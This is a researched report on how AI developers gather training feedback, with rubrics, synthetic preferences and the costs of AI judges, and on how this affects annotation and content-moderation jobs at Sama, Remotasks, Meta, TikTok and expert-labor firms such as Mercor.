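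Lambert gives a real example of ten criteria for judging answers to a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five mysterious artifacts for an exhibit. Some are nearly mechanical, such as whether the answer contains exactly five artifacts. Another is whether the answer conveys "intrigue and mystery", which the AI judge has to decide using its own taste.

People write a rubric once per prompt, whereas annotators who compare answers have more work whenever the model produces more answers. Models can also do much of the rubric writing. Lambert reproduces instructions that tell a model to read a science question and an ideal answer, then write 7 to 20 weighted criteria, including penalties for common mistakes. A developer can also start with one general rubric for a whole field and have a model adapt it to each prompt. Humans may then supply only the ideal answer, the general rubric and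 some checking. A small team of experts could handle that, and who they are matters more as the team shrinks.

Developers can use rubrics and automatic checks together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes researchers who used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone. Other researchers it covers used rubrics to penalize spurious steps in mathematical solutions that reached the right answer.

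### Synthetic conversations

All these methods still need prompts and answers to judge, and these can also be synthetic. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, gave a small model a randomly chosen persona and had it write a user's message. The model then continued the conversation for up to three turns and produced two candidate replies to the last message. A larger model compared the replies 32 times, in random order, and the majority vote decided. This produced 105,005 helpfulness comparisons for roughly $1,070, or about one cent each.

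They then compared how much human and synthetic data improve models for a given budget. Three small open models got most of the benefit of synthetic data from the first few hundred dollars' worth. A $1,000 budget bought 769 human comparisons, and training on them barely improved the models' helpfulness. With the 10,000 comparisons that $13,000 bought, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. The gains from synthetic data may have leveled off early because one small model wrote all the conversations and one judge labeled them, so more examples added little new information.

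These results may overstate how well the synthetic version did, because an AI judge also graded the finished models and might favor those trained on another AI judge's verdicts. Two of the researchers checked its grading on 50 helpfulness comparisons. It agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two agreed with each other 80% of the time. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample is small. The synthetic version needed little human judgment, since no annotator wrote or compared anything in its training data.

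Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and AI feedback rarely did better than using the better source alone, and Lee and colleagues got no improvement from adding AI feedback to human feedback. Choosing which comparisons go to people looks more promising. Lambert cites work in which the best arrangement sent a set of difficult cases to people and most of the rest to AI. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes one such system, HyPER, which predicts how good a reward model would be under different divisions of the work and picks the best division. Its tests covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to a language model trained on the result.

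### The price of 100,000 comparisons

Lambert puts the cost of a human preference comparison at $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30, an estimate based on what Anthropic paid crowdworkers for red-teaming in 2022. At that price, 100,000 comparisons cost $130,000 in labor, excluding the vendor's margin and project management costs.

The estimate for the AI judge assumes that the instructions, prompt and two answers total 1,500 tokens, and that the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. It compares each pair twice, once in each order. That makes 200,000 judgments, or 300 million tokens read and 100 million written. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Natural20's June 2026 newsletter *Mythos 5 just got released*. *Scoring What Matters*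 (2026) gives prices for two much cheaper Chinese models, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen Flash.

| Judge | Cost of 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|
| People, at $10 each | $1,000,000 |
| People, at $1.30 each | $130,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $8,000 |
| DeepSeek Flash | $207 |
| Qwen Flash | $76 |

A comparison costs $1.30 when a person makes it and eight cents, about 16 times less, when Fable 5 does. Qwen Flash is about 1,700 times cheaper than a person. Lambert's own figure for AI feedback, less than a cent per comparison, assumes GPT-4o, an older model. Fable 5's cost depends heavily on how long it reasons, and it would cost as much as a person if it wrote about 12,700 tokens before each verdict.

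The human work that remains can cost more than the AI feedback. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Checking 1% of them takes 83 hours, or around two weeks, and costs $1,300 at the crowdworker's price, many times the whole bill for Qwen Flash. Sending the hardest 10% to experts at $10 each instead costs $100,000. That saves the developer little compared with having generalists do everything, although it may well produce better data.

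### What leading developers use now

Human comparisons remain in use despite these prices. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Careless mistakes by different annotators partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but an AI judge can repeat the same mistake every time. However, human annotators can also share a bias.

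Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the proportions of human and AI feedback, but their recent documents show that both companies use people and models to make training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of people on data platforms, as its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 did. In January 2026, the company announced in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses. Both people and models therefore rank answers for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Opus 5, mentions preference data used in reinforcement learning but does not give the shares that came from people and models.

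OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't mention preference comparisons of answers, which leaves open whether people still make them for OpenAI's newest models. It says that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and more specialized models generated synthetic data, for purposes that can include following instructions, coding and safety. OpenAI and its vendors also create data, and the company worked with "experienced professionals" on examples of real office work.

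According to Lambert, Nvidia has combined human preference data from Scale AI with AI feedback in training its Nemotron models. Less is public about Anthropic's practice. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, records that the company gets human data from internal teams and outside vendors but treats the main sources of its synthetic data as proprietary.

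Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects them to add people as their operations grow. OpenAI and Anthropic instead started with a few dozen contractors and added AI judges later.

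## What has happened to annotation jobs in Kenya, India and the Philippines, and is AI the cause?

In Kenya, the best-documented losses of annotation work followed decisions by one platform and one client, neither of which publicly gave AI as the reason. Developers do have a financial reason to replace annotators, since an AI judge can compare two answers for eight cents, while paying a person to do it costs $1.30. But that difference doesn't explain why any particular annotator lost work. The Kenyan events are also a poor guide to India and the Philippines, where it is unclear whether annotation jobs have grown or shrunk.

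AI taking over the task is only one possible cause of a lost job. A client may leave after a scandal, lawsuits may ruin an outsourcing firm, a company may move the work to another country, or buyers may decide they want experts instead of generalists. These causes can overlap, and a worker who sees an empty task queue may not be able to tell which of them is responsible.

### Remotasks leaves Kenya

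In March 2024 Remotasks, Scale AI's task platform, emailed its Kenyan users that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from March 8. It took them off their projects and promised to pay for finished work. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) reported that the emails gave no specific reason.

Remotasks had been popular with young unemployed Kenyans and people who needed a second income. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) lists copywriting, media labeling and AI model training among its tasks. Some of this work probably involved writing or judging a chatbot's answers, so the platform's exit is more relevant to chatbots than the larger and better-known layoffs at Sama.

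Some users also lost money held in their payment accounts. According to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own industry, the payment service AirTM froze workers' accounts over claims that they had obtained Remotasks funds improperly. AirTM sent the money back to Remotasks, which permanently closed the workers' accounts on March 9. The Inquiry maintains that the workers had rightfully earned the money. If Remotasks believed that fraud was common in Kenya, that could be another reason it left, though the company didn't give it as one.

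Remotasks cut off Nigeria and Pakistan in the same month, the technology journalist Gold reported, citing the news site Rest of World. This is some evidence against automation as the direct cause. A model that learns to label street scenes can replace people who do that work in any country, so the losses should depend on the type of task. Here they depended on the country, which looks more like a decision about where to operate. Automation could still have contributed, because if AI had left Scale with fewer tasks to hand out, the company might have pulled out of the countries where it was hardest to operate.

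Some of the people who lost access may have kept working under other names. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people with American or European accounts hire someone, usually in a poorer country, to do the tasks and split the pay with them. AlgorithmWatch followed one advertisement to a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", which had no apparent official link to the company. A Kenyan who lost an account in March could therefore have returned to work in April through a German account, for part of the former pay, and the job would have appeared in the platform's records to have moved from Kenya to Germany.

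### Meta ends its contract with Sama

Sama started in 2008 as a social enterprise to bring digital work to people in poor communities. Meta first hired it in 2017 to label data. About 1,500 people worked on that contract, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta closes East African content moderation hub run by Sama*. Within two years Sama was also moderating content for Meta in Nairobi.

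Sama had shed work before 2026, for reasons that had little to do with AI. In early 2022 it dropped its project for OpenAI. Vota (2026) recounts in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that most of the roughly three dozen people on that project moved to lower-paid work and the rest lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama gave up content moderation and cut about 200 jobs, blaming the economic climate. The moderation work went to Majorel, another contractor in Nairobi, so people in the same city kept doing it. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lawsuit alleges discriminatory hiring practices*, 43 of the moderators dispute that redundancy was the real cause and say the companies were punishing them for organizing.

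The contract that ended in 2026 was for data labeling. In late February, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama's annotators were labeling video recorded by users of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret it. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*, the annotators described seeing people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details.

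A worker called Grace told Arends that the task queues were empty by about midnight on the day the story appeared, and that a search for the leakers followed. On April 16, Sama issued 1,108 employees in Nairobi with redundancy notices that took effect six days later. Most of them worked on the canceled project, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), and Sama had failed to persuade Meta to continue it.

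The companies disagree about why it ended. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, but wouldn't say which ones. Sama said it had received no notice of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, told the BBC, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished, that Meta meant "standards of secrecy". In his view, the company was retaliating against people who had talked.

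Meta and Wambalo both attribute the end of the work to a client leaving rather than to automation. The timing fits that explanation, since automation usually reduces a team's work over months, as a model handles more of the easy items, whereas Grace described work that stopped in one night. The Next Web also reports that Meta sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025, over three times as many as the year before, so there was probably more footage to label.

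The possible savings were also small. Vota cites a study that found pay of about $301 a month at Sama's Nairobi center. At that rate, which is some years old, 1,108 people would earn about $4 million a year. Meta would have paid Sama more than the wages, but even several times that sum would be small next to the $14.3 billion that Meta was investing in Scale AI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). The exposé could cost Meta far more. British and Kenyan regulators began asking questions, and an American law firm filed a class action accusing Meta of false advertising about privacy.

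AI may still have made Sama easier to drop. If a model could already label most of the footage, Meta could lose a thousand annotators with little disruption. It is unclear from the public statements whether the remaining work went to another contractor, went to a model or simply stopped.

### What the workers lost

In the same study, David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, economists at MIT, followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's basic AI training and were randomly assigned to different groups. Vota reports that the group given both the training and a job referral to Sama's Nairobi center had monthly earnings 37% higher than the comparison group's and unemployment 10 percentage points lower. Women in that group earned 60% more. Those who received the training without the referral were no better off two and a half years later.

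So the benefit came from the job, and the training alone did little for people's prospects. This suggests that laid-off annotators may not find similar work easily. More hopefully, people in the same study who had worked at the center and left still reported higher earnings at the end. But who left wasn't random, and workers with a better offer were probably more likely to go.

They also left one at a time, while Sama was hiring. According to Vota, nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills start looking for work in one city in the same month. In 2011 he promoted this kind of work as a way for young people to escape poverty. He now argues that the development organizations that backed Sama never accounted for the risk that one client would leave.

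### Sama's liquidation

After the layoffs, Sama said it would continue annotating data and evaluating AI models, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Less than seven months later, on November 9, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had written to its creditors that it was winding down and liquidating its assets. Sama gave litigation as the reason.

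Former Facebook moderators who worked for Sama are seeking $1.6 billion in a case that was still open in April, according to the Associated Press (2026). *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports another suit against Meta and Sama, for about $28 million. Sama had stopped moderating content in 2023, so its remaining annotators may have lost their employer because of a business it had left more than three years earlier.

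A company's letter to its creditors isn't neutral, since managers may prefer to blame lawsuits rather than their dependence on one client. The two problems were probably connected, since legal bills are much harder to pay after losing a major source of income, and new clients may be reluctant to sign with a firm that is being sued for $1.6 billion. Automation could also have hurt Sama if its other clients were ordering less labeling because models did more of it. But the reason Sama gave its creditors does not suggest this, so the collapse is weak evidence that AI is destroying annotation jobs.

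### India and the Philippines

Kenya's losses don't necessarily extend to India and the Philippines. Sama's liquidation presumably affects its operations in India, but all 1,108 redundancies were in Nairobi. Gold doesn't list India or the Philippines among the countries Remotasks left in March 2024. Scale may or may not have moved Kenyan tasks to either country.

Most of the evidence on Filipino annotators concerns their working conditions. People who labeled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale told Silva about low pay and missing benefits. Their accounts help in judging the quality of the jobs, but not whether there were more or fewer of them a year later. The World Bank's estimates of gig workers can't show a change in annotation jobs either, because they describe one period and cover many other kinds of work.

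Total outsourcing employment is a poor substitute for figures on annotation jobs. Both countries have large outsourcing industries that include call centers and back-office work, so total employment could rise while annotation employment fell, or the reverse.

International bodies such as the International Labour Organization and the International Monetary Fund publish estimates of how exposed jobs are to AI. These are generally based on how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or assist with. They are therefore judgments about what could happen, and don't show how many jobs have been lost or whether a typist, for example, lost work because a model took over the task or because the employer lost a contract. Annotators, whom national statistics seldom count, are also hard to find in these estimates.

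Some newer data work still depends on people, including recording speech in regional languages and filming everyday chores so that robots can learn the movements. This work could keep many Indians and Filipinos employed, but it doesn't involve judging chatbots' answers. Employment in the data industry could therefore hold steady while the number of people who give feedback to chatbots falls.

### How well each cause fits

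The Kenyan events support the possible causes to very different degrees.

| Possible cause | Remotasks leaves Kenya, 2024 | Meta drops Sama, 2026 | Sama liquidates, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the task | Possible, no direct evidence | Unlikely as the main cause | Possible, weak evidence |
| Client leaves after a scandal | No sign of one | Best explanation | Probably contributed |
| Lawsuits | No sign of any | Possible background | Sama's stated reason |
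| Work moves to another country | Fits the pattern best | Possible | Possible for other clients |
| Demand moves to experts | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |

A move toward experts is a poor explanation for the end of the smart-glasses contract, because labeling objects in a kitchen doesn't require a degree. It is a more plausible explanation for Remotasks, whose tasks included writing. Lawsuits may also have influenced Meta, which had been a defendant alongside Sama since 2022, but Meta had kept giving Sama work for most of that time.

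Commercial rivalry is another possible cause. Fortune reported in June 2025 that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale AI, which Google had also said it would leave after their rival Meta invested in it. If an annotator on a Scale platform ran out of OpenAI tasks that summer, the deal between Meta and Scale, both American companies, is one possible reason, though the annotator could easily have blamed AI.

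### A growing market and shrinking generalist work

Arends cites a Global Insight Services forecast that the market for data annotation and labeling will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034, or about 24% a year. Kenya also still had plenty of work in early 2026. In March, 404 Media reported that Kenyans were still doing the underpaid work behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots.

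The main evidence that low-paid generalist work is shrinking is that AI judges cost a fraction of what people do, and published methods that use them can match human feedback on some tests. This is a good reason to expect fewer generalist jobs for each model trained, but it doesn't show how many jobs have been lost. The layoffs in Nairobi are counted job losses, but most of those jobs ended for reasons other than automation.

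Both can be true because the forecast is about money. Suppose buyers spend $100, with $80 going to generalists and $20 to experts. If total spending then doubles to $200 but only 30% goes to generalists, they receive $60, which at unchanged rates of pay means a quarter less work. Some of the new spending may also go to annotation software and involve very little labor.

Growth in demand could also preserve generalist jobs. In the earlier example of automatic pre-labeling, a model that was right nine times out of ten cut 100 hours of work to about 43. Buyers would then have to order 2.3 times as much labeling to keep the same people busy. If labeling volume grew 24% a year, the forecast rate for revenue, that would take about four years. Volume could grow faster or slower than revenue, and models will keep improving in the meantime, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly demand has to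 rise.

Total spending is probably growing while generalists get a smaller share of it. It is much less certain whether they also have fewer total hours of work, and the answer probably differs between drawing boxes around cars and comparing a chatbot's answers.

### Records that could separate the causes

Separating the causes would require monthly data on the hours people work, broken down by type of task, client and country, and on the share of each task done by AI. Automation should reduce hours first in tasks that models have become good at, across many vendors at about the same time. After a scandal, hours should drop suddenly at one vendor. If a company has moved the work, the lost hours should reappear in another country. A switch to experts should raise average hourly pay.

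Suppose that over one year a vendor's hours fell by 60% for drawing boxes around objects and by 10% for transcribing Swahili. A lawsuit or a bad reputation would probably have hurt both. The larger fall in box drawing suggests a cause specific to that work, such as automation. An analyst would still have to check that the work had not moved to vendors elsewhere and that no large client for it had left.

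The companies hold different parts of this record. Meta must know what it did with the smart-glasses footage after February. Scale can count tasks by country, although rented accounts would distort the result. Sama's liquidator should have its contracts and invoices, which could show whether other clients had been ordering less before the Meta contract ended. Subcontracting makes the parts harder to combine, because a developer may know how many labels it bought but not how many people made them.

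Public data is much coarser. Globeistan's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* describes maps that trace data work from 39 African countries to subcontractors, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe. The maps help identify the employers, but finding a cause would also require a record of hours over time. *Inside Africa's tech layoffs* (Awojide, 2026) reports at least 56 rounds of layoffs in African technology between January 2023 and March 2026. That count covers the whole sector and stops just before the redundancies at Sama.

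Workers could collect some of the missing data themselves. The Data Labelers Association has more than a thousand members in Kenya. If a few hundred of them logged their hours, the type of task and the days when no work was available, they could distinguish a sudden cutoff from a slow decline. They still couldn't tell whether a model or a person in another country had taken over the work.

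## How far has AI replaced human content moderators?

Meta has said that it is replacing contracted content moderators with AI. Neither Meta nor Scale AI gave that explanation for the annotation jobs lost in Kenya. The Financial Times reported that by June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the decisions that Meta would otherwise have sent to human reviewers. TikTok has also cut moderators in several countries, but it described its latest cuts as a reorganization. Both companies still employ people to review posts.

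### How a platform divides the work

A moderation system starts with a model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. The model can be a classifier trained only for this task, or a large language model that reads the rule along with the post. The system removes posts with very high scores, leaves up posts with very low scores, and sends uncertain cases to a person. Most appeals at Meta also go to a person, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report.

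The platform chooses how confident the model must be to act without human review. Suppose a model checks a million suspicious posts a day. Its confidence is at least 99% for 700,000 of them, 95% to 99% for 150,000, 80% to 95% for 100,000, and below 80% for the remaining 50,000, which are the hard cases. A reviewer needs three minutes for a hard case and one minute for any other, and can review for 400 minutes a day.

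| Model acts alone if at least | Posts sent to people | Share that are hard cases | Reviewers needed | Model's mistakes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sure | 300,000 | 17% | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 95% sure | 150,000 | 33% | 625 | 5,900 |
| 80% sure | 50,000 | 100% | 375 | 17,900 |

The last column uses assumed error rates for the model of 0.2% on the posts in its most confident group, 3% in the next and 12% in the third. People would also have made some mistakes on those posts. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 80% cuts the number of posts reviewers handle by five-sixths but the number of reviewer jobs by only five-eighths, because the remaining posts take longer to review.

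Automation could spare reviewers some of the worst material, because the cases that are hard for a model aren't necessarily the most disturbing. For example, a model may classify a beheading video with high confidence but a joke that quotes a slur with low confidence.

A platform can also cut staff without lowering its threshold if it gets a better model. If a new model were at least 99% confident about 850,000 posts and the same 50,000 remained hard, the platform could keep the 99% threshold and need only 625 reviewers. The model would make about 1,700 mistakes a day instead of 5,900. Either way, 375 people lose their jobs, so you can't tell from a layoff whether the AI has improved or the platform has accepted more errors.

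Platforms can also enforce fewer rules. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from a network of digital-rights groups, notes that X dismantled much of its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. The Center for Countering Digital Hate then found that the use of derogatory terms had risen by 58% for gay men and 62% for transgender people. X had also reinstated suspended accounts, so the staff cuts may explain only part of the rise.

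### Meta's plan and its contractors

Meta said in May 2025 that it was relying more on AI to enforce its rules, according to an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2025). That year it also narrowed its own searches for violations to focus on illegal and severe content, which probably reduced the need for reviewers regardless of how well its AI worked.

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that had supplied moderators. Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled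 accounts and reports to the police.

In June, the Financial Times reported that the change was happening faster than that. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had replaced human reviewers for half of all review requests, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Summaries of the report disagree on whether Meta reached the halfway mark in 2025 (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*) or 2026 (凤凰网科技). The figure measures requests rather than jobs, and if the models took the easier requests, those left to people would make up more than half of the original work.

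Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to tests in which its models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. The models had a much larger advantage in the solicitation test, which covered one kind of content. An employee quoted in the report said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta has not published enough about its tests for outsiders to settle the dispute.

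Contractors have lost the most jobs so far. In November 2026, Accenture told about 1,400 people working on Meta's projects in Lisbon that it wanted roughly 950 of them to leave voluntarily, according to RTP's *Accenture prepara saída de 17% dos trabalhadores em Portugal* (2026). Accenture cited "significant changes" in its client's demand and did not mention AI. But Meta had announced eight months earlier that AI would reduce its use of such vendors, so AI is a more likely cause here than in the Nairobi layoffs.

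It is less clear whether AI replaced moderators in Barcelona. The Canadian company Telus laid off 2,062 people there in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a small union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation. More than half of the laid-off workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

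### TikTok's cuts

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them using automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). That percentage doesn't measure AI's share of all moderation, because it leaves out every video that a moderator watched and decided to keep. The other 3% of removals could be as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day.

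On July 1, 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there. Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) quotes a union letter that lists rule writers and local-language experts among those at risk. TikTok also planned to create 320 jobs, for a net loss of about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

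TikTok cut safety staff in Singapore and Malaysia at about the same time. It told The Straits Times that it was "centralising portions of our workforce within key operating hubs", and did not attribute the cuts to AI (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). Israel reports that platforms are moving some of the work to cheaper countries. In August, TikTok also announced that it would close its Nashville office (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026).

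| Employer and place | When | Jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telus, for Meta, Barcelona | 2025 | 2,062 | The Straits Times |
| TikTok, Netherlands | 2025 | 300 | Israel |
| TikTok, Germany | 2025 | 150 | Israel |
| TikTok, London | August 2025 | 300 | Israel |
| TikTok, Dublin | from August 2026 | 667, or about 300 after new posts | The Irish Times |
| TikTok, Nashville | October 2026 | 250, including moderation staff | Hutchinson |
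| Accenture, for Meta, Lisbon | by early 2027 | about 950 planned | RTP |

These cuts were all in Europe or the United States, where moderators cost more. If companies moved some of the work to cheaper countries, employment there may have held steady or grown while AI took over another part. The table's total would therefore overstate how many people AI has replaced.

### Swahili, Amharic, Hindi and Tagalog

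Meta claims that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. Its announcement gives no accuracy figures for individual languages, so it doesn't show how well the systems handle Swahili, Amharic, Hindi or Tagalog.

Average error rates can hide poor results in a language with few posts. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are in Swahili and people misjudge 5% of posts in every language. They make 5,000 mistakes, 50 of them in Swahili. If a model makes twice as many mistakes in Swahili but 14% fewer in everything else, it makes about 4,350 in total. That is 13% fewer than people make, the same improvement Meta reports, but Swahili speakers are much worse off.

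Meta's earlier systems did badly in two of these languages, Amharic and Swahili. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted 12 advertisements in Amharic that called for violence against Ethiopian ethnic groups, and Facebook approved all of them. It also approved hateful advertisements in Swahili. These were small tests of how Facebook screened advertisements, and they predate current language models, which are far better at these languages.

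Confidence thresholds also work less well if a model is poor at a language. Wrong decisions made with high confidence are not sent to a moderator. Low confidence scores on Amharic posts do send more of them to people, but this helps only if the company still employs moderators who read Amharic. APC warns that cutting safety teams does the most harm in places such as South Asia, where online abuse has at times led to violence offline.

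### From moderators' decisions to chatbots

Meta trained its moderation models partly on earlier decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals, according to heise. Even after those reviewers have left, their judgments can therefore still affect which posts stay up.

A classifier is trained on moderators' labels much as a reward model is trained on comparisons, so its scores also depend on who the moderators are, especially where cultures disagree about what is offensive.

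If automation leaves human moderators with only the hard cases, a classifier trained on their recent decisions gets few examples of easy ones. The platform can fill the gap with the model's own decisions, but then the model's confident mistakes become training data. To find those mistakes, the platform has to have people review a random sample of the posts the model decided alone.

A chatbot developer who filters training data with such a classifier must also choose a threshold. A low threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text about subjects such as sexual health or a massacre in the news, so the language model learns less about them.

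### OpenAI's project with Sama

The best-documented example of this route is OpenAI's project with Sama in Nairobi, which Perrigo described in a 2023 investigation for Time magazine. GPT-3, trained on web text, sometimes produced slurs or violent and sexual content. OpenAI wanted a classifier to detect such output, so from November 2021 it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture.

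About three dozen workers labeled the passages, in three teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Workers told Time they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

Workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. OpenAI's contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. At that rate, the contracts would have bought about 16,000 hours of work, for which the workers would have taken home at most about $32,000. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, still cites the workers' pay as an example of how cheaply AI companies bought this labor.

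OpenAI confirmed to Time that the work helped it remove harmful content from training data and build a tool for detecting such content, which it later added to ChatGPT. A few dozen people's labels could therefore affect a very large number of conversations. But OpenAI defined the categories, so the workers' own views would have mattered mainly in borderline cases.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after collecting images for OpenAI in a separate job, including some of child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never asked for such images and blamed a miscommunication.

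Developers can now train some safety classifiers with far fewer human labels. In early 2025 Anthropic described classifiers trained on synthetic conversations, which models generated from a list of permitted and forbidden content. People wrote the list and spent thousands of hours trying to get past the finished system. Training on synthetic conversations removes much of the reading that harmed workers in Nairobi, but it also removes most of their influence over which content is forbidden.

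### The Kenyan moderators' lawsuits

The main Kenyan lawsuits are about Sama's moderation of Facebook rather than its work for OpenAI. Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a South African, in 2019 after he tried to organize his colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama, alleging exploitation, union-busting and psychological harm.

In March 2023, 43 moderators brought a second case over the redundancies at Sama, and the group later grew to about 185. They also accuse Majorel, which took over the work, of refusing to hire them because they had worked at Sama. A Nairobi psychiatrist examined 144 of them for the case and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140. They had all sued and then volunteered to be examined, so the share among all moderators could be much lower, but that many diagnoses in one workplace is still strong evidence of serious harm.

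Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and had not employed the moderators. Kenya's labor court rejected this argument in both cases in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld those decisions in September 2024. The rulings let the cases proceed but did not decide whether Meta owed anyone compensation. Settlement talks in the larger case had failed in October 2023.

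The $1.6 billion case was still open in April 2026, and 30 former moderators have brought a separate claim. Sama is in liquidation, so the moderators may recover little from it, which makes Meta's liability more important. A ruling against Meta would make contracted moderators more expensive everywhere it hires them and give it another reason to use AI instead.

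## Whom do AI companies now hire for feedback?

AI companies increasingly buy feedback from doctors, lawyers, programmers, bankers and people with doctorates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on advertised rates, which reached $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. The men in WageIndicator's survey of Kenyan data workers averaged about $200 a month, less than some of these experts can earn in an hour.

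Generalists still do much of the work. Experts make up only 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS.

AI companies turned to experts because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding smart but remained unreliable, according to a feature from The Verge and New York magazine excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Programming was the exception because code can be checked with automatic tests. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies began paying professionals to write down what a good one contains.

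A weak job market helped AI companies recruit. Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, found in August 2025 that its listings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per listing had risen by 26%. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who take feedback work as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people who recently earned advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who want extra income.

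### The companies that sell expert work

Mercor was founded in 2023 as a hiring platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed course when AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. In November, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors had valued the company at $20 billion and that its network had more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models".

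Most of the five million people in Mercor's network cannot have earned much from it. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarizes the same report in Chinese and adds that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. Contractors would therefore have received roughly $650 million over those 18 months, an average of $130 for each person in the network. Mercor's other figure, around 30,000 professionals working in a given week, better indicates the size of its workforce.

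Handshake has grown even faster. The Information reported in 2026 that its annualized revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and $10 million at most a year earlier. This figure is also gross, so it includes what Handshake pays contractors.

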